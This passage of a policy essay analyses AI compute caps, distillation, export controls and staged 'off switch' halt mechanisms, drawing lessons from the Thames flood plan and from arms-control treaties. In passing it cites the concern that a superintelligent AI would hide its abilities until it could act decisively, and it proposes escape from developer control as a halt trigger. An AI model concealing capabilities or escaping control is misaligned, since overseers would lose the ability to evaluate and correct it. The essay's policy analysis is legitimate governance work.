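operations today. Suppose that a dangerous ability would take 10²⁶ operations now, a hundred times the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴. The ceiling then keeps that ability out of reach for log 100 ÷ log *g* years.

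| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Years until the ceiling stops working |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 |
| 13-fold | 1.8 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 |

The first row uses the treaty draft's own estimate. The 13 comes from Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research by Epoch. They calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it had fallen about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

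But this is the price of running a model, and it may be a poor guide to the computation needed to train one. Companies sometimes train a small model for much longer than usual to make it cheap to run, which lowers the price but raises the training computation. Prices also depend on profit margins. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because the first company to reach that level can briefly charge extra for it.

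Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier work that found a 24.5-fold fall on one mathematics benchmark and a 3.2-fold fall on another. The figure of 60 comes from a LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which concerns algorithmic progress directly, though one participant in the discussion gave several reasons to think it too high. For training, a figure near 3 seems a safer guess than 13 or 60, but planners should allow for a cap lasting only a year or two.

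Governments could keep lowering the ceiling. If they had to cut it to a third of its level each year, it would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² operations within 4.2 years, and 16 H100s can do 10²² operations in a week. Inspectors would then have to police equipment that a university department can afford.

Some people conclude from this erosion that governments should act early, and others that they shouldn't rely on thresholds at all. The formula gives some support to both views. Research continues whether or not a cap is in force, so the date when the compute needed for the dangerous ability falls below the cap doesn't depend on when governments adopt the cap. In the first row, a cap adopted today gives 4.2 years of protection, while one adopted in three years gives 1.2. Waiting three years therefore loses most of the benefit, but even a cap adopted today would protect for only a few years.

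The treaty restricts research to make a cap last longer. If the restrictions reduced the yearly factor from 3 to 1.5, the cap would work for about 11 years. Relying on a cap for more than a few years therefore means relying on the research controls, but inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can check what researchers are thinking about.

A cap on training also does little about models that already exist. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. If someone trains a dangerous model before the cap takes effect, something similar may run on home computers a year later, far below any limit governments could enforce. This is a strong reason to adopt a cap before anybody trains such a model.

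### What distillation changes

Chinese developers can also make up for a shortage of chips by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to improve an Alibaba model. The expensive American model had to answer each question only once, and the researchers could reuse its answers as often as they liked.

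Nobody outside these companies knows how much of China's progress distillation explains. In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, published an advisory on six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, describes distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and said that advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered.

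The advisory is good evidence that large-scale distillation happened but weaker evidence of how much it contributed, because the agencies don't compare a distilled model with one trained without American outputs. They also list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, although Anthropic didn't release it until that September.

Export controls work less well under either explanation. If distillation explains most of the progress, Chinese companies can get much of the benefit of American chips without owning them. If better engineering explains it, they need fewer chips than the US government assumed. American companies can do something about distillation, but not about better engineering. The agencies recommend that American companies look for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. These measures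 are cheap compared with giving up billions of dollars in chip sales, and companies can drop them at any time.

Distillation weakens export controls, but it somewhat strengthens a binding cap that covers the leading developers. A developer that depends on distillation needs someone else to build a stronger model first, and according to the Reuters investigation, distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. If the leaders stop, the distillers soon run out of better models to copy. Distillation could even make a unilateral American pause less futile, because Chinese companies might catch up and then slow down. But this holds only if the agencies are right about how much those companies depend on American models, and it would be reckless to base a pause on that assumption.

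### Whether the state can be trusted

A government might abuse its control over chips to weaken its opponents, or it might just use that control badly. There is more recent evidence of bad use. Reuters links the decision to allow H200 sales to months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve such sales faster.

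Neither report suggests tyranny, and there may have been sensible reasons for the sales. But a policy that changes in response to lobbying and summits can have the drawbacks of both strict and lenient controls. Chinese companies can buy some American chips for now, and they still have a strong reason to invest in their own because the US government may cut them off again.

An abusive government would be a much bigger problem, and the harm it could do depends on the measure. It could learn from training reports what its AI companies were doing. A chip register would show who owned the hardware, which is more sensitive, but officials would still have to seize it. If the government ran the monitored sites, it could decide which companies, universities or political movements got to use advanced AI.

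International inspection would reduce this danger somewhat, since each side would have a reason to object if the other used the sites to build AI for itself. But inspection wouldn't stop either government from mistreating its own citizens.

### Who benefits from controls

Barnett and Scher argue that the ability to monitor and restrict AI development is worth having even for people who doubt that AI will escape human control, because it would help against terrorism and geopolitical instability. This is the best argument for compute controls as a robust policy. It is convincing for measures that mainly provide information, because almost anyone who worries about AI would like to know who has 100,000 advanced chips.

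The robustness argument is less convincing for measures that deny chips to someone, because worried people disagree about who that should be. Someone who fears Chinese military power wants China to have fewer chips, while someone who fears losing control of AI wants every leading developer, including the American ones, to slow down. Export controls may make that slowdown harder to achieve. SemiAnalysis expects the November rule to push Chinese companies to do more of their training at home, where American officials can't see it. If those companies also come to rely on Chinese chips, a future agreement to limit AI will need Beijing's help to track those chips from the factory.

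A larger American lead gives American companies more time for safety work, as defenders of export controls can point out. But the rules do not require companies to use the time that way, and companies are under commercial pressure not to.

### No-regret, drastic or a bet

The table sorts the five measures into the four kinds of move and shows what happens to each measure when one of the four facts turns out badly.

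| Measure | Chips no longer scarce | Needed computation falls fast | Rivals distill well | State untrustworthy | Kind of move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Misses more runs | Misses more runs | Little change | Minor harm | No-regret |
| Chip tracking | Loses most of its value | Loses value | Little change | Some harm | Option |
| Export controls | Fail | Weaken | Weaken | Bend to lobbying | Big bet |
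| Cap on training | Hard to enforce | Lasts a year or two | Helps if leaders comply | Selective enforcement | Robust and drastic for a few years |
| Monitored sites | Hard to enforce | Small clusters matter more | Can limit use of copies | Severe harm | Big bet, unless rivals inspect each other |

Reporting counts as no-regret only if it stays simple and officials keep the reports confidential. Even in a benign world, governments would learn something useful from the reports about where AI is going and how much electricity it will need. Tracking counts as an option because it is useful mainly for making later steps possible, although a government that already restricts exports would benefit immediately by catching more smugglers.

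The value of export controls depends on how long China takes to build its own advanced chips. If advanced AI arrives before then and the United States uses its lead carefully, the controls could do a great deal of good. If China builds the chips first, the controls will have helped create a second chip industry that American inspectors can't reach. If AI then proves hard to control, the countries that need to restrain it will have lost one of their best tools. China has already invested so heavily in its own chips that lifting the controls now wouldn't restore that tool, so the case for keeping them is stronger than the case for introducing them was.

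A compute cap that binds both the United States and China comes closest to being a robust drastic move. It would do a great deal of harm if AI is benign, but governments could lift it, and most of the benefits would still arrive later. If a few hundred chips are enough to train a dangerous model in one of the scenarios considered, a cap alone would not prevent disaster in that scenario, and governments would also need controls on research or chip use. If only one country adopts a cap, its success depends on rivals following.

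Monitored sites could limit how people run models as well as train them, so they would still be of some use after a training cap stopped working. They are also the measure a bad government could abuse most. A planner who trusts the inspectors might call the sites robust, while one who doesn't will see a serious downside even in scenarios where AI is dangerous. Putting inspectors from rival countries in each site would reduce the risk of abuse, but neither the US nor China has shown any sign of letting them in.

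## Building the means to halt before deciding to halt

The most common answer to the charge of timidity is to split the drastic move into two steps. Governments build the means to stop AI development now and decide later whether to use them. They lose fairly little by preparing if AI turns out to be benign, and a halt is at least possible if it doesn't. In the invented payoff table, this option ranked first under both maximin and minimax regret. Real governments would get the payoffs in the table only if they recognized when to halt and then did so.

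### How London prepares for a rising sea

Planners call this approach adaptive planning. They take a few steps immediately, prepare others, and watch signposts, which are measurable facts that show whether they will need the prepared steps. A trigger is the signpost value at which they take the next step.

A well-known example is Thames Estuary 2100, the plan for protecting London from tidal floods. About 1.42 million people live behind 330 kilometers of walls and embankments and the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river that has operated since 1982. London will eventually need a stronger barrier, but nobody knows how fast the sea will rise.

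The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the Thames Estuary plan with its partners in 2012. The agency's *Thames Estuary Asset Management team 2100 programme* says the tasks until 2035 are to improve the existing defenses, safeguard land for future ones, influence local plans, and monitor the estuary and the climate. The largest decision is due in about 2040. *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, also from the agency, describes seven options for it, from upgrading the present barrier to building a new one downstream with two sets of gates and locks for ships. Until the agency chooses, it wants rights to the land for all seven, in an area where demand for land is very high. According to the London Climate Change Partnership (2021), the plan's alternative pathways can cope with more than 4 meters of sea level rise. The highest official projection that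 the agency uses is 1.15 meters between 1990 and 2100.

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a ten-year review, tracks ten indicators and explains one of the triggers in detail. The Thames Barrier needs maintenance between closures, so the agency wants to close it no more than 50 times a year on average. Higher walls upstream would let more tides pass safely, so the agency plans to raise them before the average reaches that limit. It projects when higher tides will cause that many closures and works back from that date. The barrier did close 50 times in the year to mid-2014, but it closed more than ten times in only two other years, and there was no statistically significant increase in closures. If the trigger had been a single year's total, the agency might have started an expensive program because of chance variation.

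*Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* summarizes the Environment Agency's first full update of the plan. The agency moved the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050 and the deadline for the barrier decision from 2050 to 2040. It kept the heights the same, so it didn't have to redesign the plan. It moved the dates partly because tide gauges had shown the sea at Southend rising by 3.6 millimeters a year since 1990, compared with an average of 1.4 since 1911, and partly because it had chosen, out of caution, to plan for a higher projection.

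### An off switch and the brakes

Barnett and Scher want governments to build the equivalent for AI, an off switch, before any halt. In a briefing on extinction risk, MIRI (2024) would start by identifying the relevant parties, tracking the hardware, and confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites. Governments would then write shutdown protocols and settle the chain of command.

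Barnett and Scher accept that there may be no consensus for a halt, but think it should be uncontroversial for humanity to have the ability to halt if it decides to. Even people who expect alignment to be easy could want that ability to protect against terrorism, or in case they are wrong. MIRI hopes the ability to halt will win more support than a ban because it would protect against smaller AI accidents.

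This argument works well for the cheaper parts of the switch, such as a chip register and a rehearsed emergency procedure, but is much weaker for monitored sites. It therefore makes sense to build the switch in stages, just as London is setting aside land for several flood barriers without building any of them yet.

Carlsmith calls the same idea "building the brakes", by which he means giving humanity the option to restrain AI if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. He is arguing against people who accept that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only if it slows AI down, but still reject restraint. For those scenarios, he writes, their position amounts to "our plan is to die". This is a strong argument for having brakes, but it doesn't show when to use them.

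The partial halt that Carlsmith prefers would work like the "responsible scaling" policies of some AI companies, with a separate safety standard for each new level of capability. The standards could change with conditions. For instance, if unapproved projects were catching up, waiting for a very high level of assurance might no longer be worthwhile. So governments that build an off switch should also prepare the tests that would let developers restart. Carlsmith suspects that countries are less likely to adopt a regime with no plan for restarting.

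| | Thames Estuary 2100 | A staged halt on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Do now | Maintain walls, safeguard land, measure | Register chips, test inspection methods, write shutdown procedures |
| Decide later | Which barrier to build | Whether to halt, and for how long |
| Signposts | Sea level, barrier closures, state of the walls | AI's share of AI research, results of safety tests |
| Trigger | Projected average of 50 closures a year, for the upstream walls | None agreed |
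| Time from decision to effect | About 30 years for a new barrier | Unknown |

### Anthropic's conditions for a pause

In June 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, said it wanted the world to have this option. Its post *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* dates the post to June 4.

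Favaro and Clark write that AI has not reached this point and may never reach it, but could do so sooner than most institutions are prepared for. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. Claude's research judgment was weaker. In 129 cases where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, the best model proposed a better next step 64 percent of the time. When the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

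Anthropic sets these conditions for a meaningful slowdown or pause:

1. Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, agree to stop under the same conditions.
2. Each can verify that the others have stopped.
3. The agreement specifies what triggers the pause, what lifts it, and who adjudicates.

Anthropic expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if the means of verification existed and the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is weaker than a promise, and the post doesn't propose a trigger, a test for resuming or an adjudicator. Anthropic says it will research verification and organize discussions with policymakers and other companies.

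Much of the reaction was about how demanding the conditions are. A commentary from Fudan University concludes that both the United States and China would have to take part. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". But less demanding proposals have had little success. Lawfare points out that no company paused after the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

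An earlier scheme, *Coordinated Pausing*, does propose a trigger. When any frontier developer discovers sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model, all frontier developers pause certain work until they have analyzed the discovery. A developer therefore doesn't fall behind by reporting a danger. However, the leading developer still has a reason not to search thoroughly for dangers, and one that is behind might welcome a report of danger.

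### If the warning comes too late

MIRI thinks a "wait and see" approach is probably not survivable, because a superintelligent AI would hide its abilities until it could act decisively. MIRI still supports a switch that governments would use later, because it thinks the evidence is already sufficient and is waiting for political will. An adaptive planner who is waiting for evidence can't use the same argument to justify the delay.

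How early the trigger must come depends on how long it takes to impose a halt. A common signpost is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that AI can complete half the time. According to Anthropic, this length has been doubling about every four months, up from an earlier trend of seven. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a month, or 160 working hours. If a halt takes *L* months to impose and the length doubles every *d* months, the trigger can be no higher than

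160 ÷ 2^(*L*/*d*) hours.

| Time needed to impose a halt | Latest trigger, doubling every 4 months | Latest trigger, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 19 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| 1 year | 20 hours | 49 hours |
| 3 months | 95 hours | 119 hours |

The table shows that governments could wait much longer to call a halt if they prepared for it first. Without preparation, a halt might easily take three years to negotiate and enforce, so at the faster rate governments would have to trigger it when models could manage 19-minute tasks. Models passed that level between March 2024, when Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks, and the following spring, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of an hour and a half. With a mechanism that could bring about a halt in a year, governments could wait until models managed 20-hour tasks. Models have probably passed that level too. METR, which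 runs these measurements, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, and on the four-month trend models would have passed 20 hours around the middle of 2026.

A different danger level would give different numbers, and the calculation assumes steady progress, which recursive self-improvement could disrupt. METR also said that 16 hours was near the upper limit of what it could measure without new tasks. A signpost is of little use if it can't be measured near the trigger. Anthropic acknowledges that people may be unable to build the tools needed to tell which path AI is on.

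Even London's planners, who had a century of tide records and no rival trying to mislead them, may have set their dates too late. On August 6, 2026, the Environment Agency added a summary of a new monitoring review to *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), the plan's main page. Eleven days later, RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that London will need a new barrier 20 years earlier than planned. If that means 2050 instead of 2070, and the agency needs the 30 years it had allowed between decision and operation, it should have decided in 2020. Some of those years are presumably slack, but the agency had planned to have the land ready only by 2050.

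### If people dispute or ignore the trigger

A tide gauge measures the water that floods London, but AI's share of a company's code is not dangerous in itself, so people who accept the figure can still disagree about what follows from it. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), for example, cites the project's own research to dispute the claim that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI. Someone who rejects that claim would see no reason to halt even if AI wrote all the code.

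Governments could choose a trigger closer to the harm, such as a model escaping its developer's control during a test. More people would accept it, but it would leave less time to respond. Reasonable people can usually dispute a trigger that comes early enough to be useful, so the parties need to agree on the trigger and who judges it before anyone knows whom it will hurt. The judge should also be independent. Anthropic used a separate copy of Claude to judge whether the model's research suggestions were better than the researchers'. That is reasonable for an exploratory study, but hardly for a decision that could cost rival companies billions of dollars.

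Even an undisputed trigger has no effect if the people responsible ignore it. The Environment Agency maintains only 12 percent of the estuary's fixed defenses, and many of the rest belong to private landowners. If an owner in the London area neglects a flood wall, an 1879 act allows the agency to do the work and charge the owner. Outside that area, the agency has no express power to make owners act.

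A similar rule could apply to AI. A developer's permission to train larger models might lapse automatically when a model fails a test, unless a regulator publicly renews it. A government that wanted training to continue would then have to take responsibility for that decision. Under the proposal by Fist and colleagues, a breach would only make the government consider a response. Automatic rules make false alarms more harmful, so the first stop should probably be short. They are also much weaker between countries, because nobody can act in place of the Chinese or US government as the Environment Agency can for a landowner.

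### If governments misuse the switch

Governments with the power to halt AI might use that power for their own ends, or use it too soon. As possible safeguards for an international system, Carlsmith mentions dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency, and adding sunset clauses, which end a power on a fixed date unless someone renews it.

These safeguards can make the switch slower. Requiring three bodies to agree before a halt begins prevents one corrupt official from starting it, but also lets one stubborn official delay it. A sensible compromise might let a single body order a stop of a few weeks and require a legislature, or several governments, to approve anything longer.

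Premature use seems the smaller problem. In the invented payoff table, the largest regret from building the capacity to halt would still be 20 even if governments had a 50 percent chance of using it needlessly in the benign scenario, with the same result as halting now. This is because more is at stake in the scenario where AI is dangerous. The calculation leaves out deliberate abuse, which could do harm in any scenario and last much longer than a mistaken pause.

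The switch could also affect behavior before anyone uses it. If companies expect a pause to preserve their relative positions, they have a reason to hurry to get ahead before it starts. A trigger that depends on each developer's own test results would add to the problem, since a developer might postpone the tests until it had finished its next model.

### Binding a rival without locking everyone in

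People who worry about a needless halt want it to be easy to end. But if a country can easily leave an agreement, its rivals may suspect that it is preparing to leave and prepare to do the same, in which case the agreement won't restrain anyone for long.

Part of this conflict comes from failing to distinguish between the parties lifting a halt together and one party withdrawing on its own. A good agreement would make the first fairly easy and the second hard. Past treaties have used expiry dates, review clauses and notice periods to manage both, with mixed results.

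The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which Anthropic cites as a precedent for verification, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. The ban had no end date, but the right to inspect expired after 13 years, in 2001. When the United States publicly accused Russia of cheating in 2014, inspections had been over for more than a decade, and there was no neutral judge to settle the dispute. The United States withdrew in 2019 after giving the required six months' notice. It would be better for an AI agreement to let the limits expire before the inspections, so that each side could still see what the other was doing when development resumed.

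Notice periods are useful mainly because they give time to negotiate. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice to leave. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, then suspended its withdrawal after talks with the United States, one day before it took effect. In 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed it needed to give only the one remaining day of notice. A country leaving an AI agreement could also use the notice period to train a model. Notice therefore offers little protection unless inspectors stay until the end and the other parties can restart quickly. This is partly why MIRI's draft makes a departing country give up its large chip clusters.

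An expiry date can help persuade cautious countries to join a treaty, but it also creates a risk that the treaty will lapse. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was two days from expiring when the two governments renewed it in 2021, and its terms allowed no extension beyond February 2026.

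The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is the closest of these treaties to the Thames plan. Its members must review the science at least every four years, and they can then tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers without every country having to ratify the change. If they can't reach consensus, a large enough majority can bind the rest. They first agreed to halve the use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. A country can leave only after four years under the limits and a further year's notice, and it then faces restrictions on trade in the chemicals.

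An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's scheduled reviews, its penalties for leaving, and its power to change limits by vote, and members could vote to loosen limits as well as tighten them. The protocol's ability to survive cheating would be harder to copy. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and later work traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell, and the ozone layer kept recovering. With AI, one undetected project might be enough to cause the disaster the agreement was meant to prevent. The United States and China are also unlikely to accept a majority vote on their most important technology, so each would probably keep a veto.

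### When staging fails

A staged halt needs more things to go right than an immediate one. The warning has to come in time, governments have to act on it, and the halt has to hold. If each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, a staged halt prevents the disaster about 51 percent of the time when AI is dangerous. An immediate halt only has to hold, so on the same figures it succeeds 80 percent of the time. Staging offers less protection, but it avoids a needless halt if AI is benign.

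If there is a 10 percent chance that AI is dangerous, staging is better, ignoring the cost of preparation, when a needless halt would do more than about 3 percent as much harm as the disaster. If the chance is 50 percent, that threshold rises to about 29 percent. If better preparation raised each of the three chances to 95 percent, the 29 percent threshold would fall to 9 percent.

People who give extinction enormous weight will still want to halt now if they can, while others may prefer to wait. Both groups should agree that staging stops helping if a halt would take longer to impose than the warning allows, or if it will soon be too late to build the means to halt. In either case, waiting for the trigger amounts to deciding not to halt.

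Staging can also fail at the start, because much of the means to halt consists of inspections that rivals must accept. If one government refuses them today, the other side can build little outside its own borders. A single country or company can still stop alone. Anthropic writes that one developer could do this immediately, but expects that it would mostly change who is in the lead.
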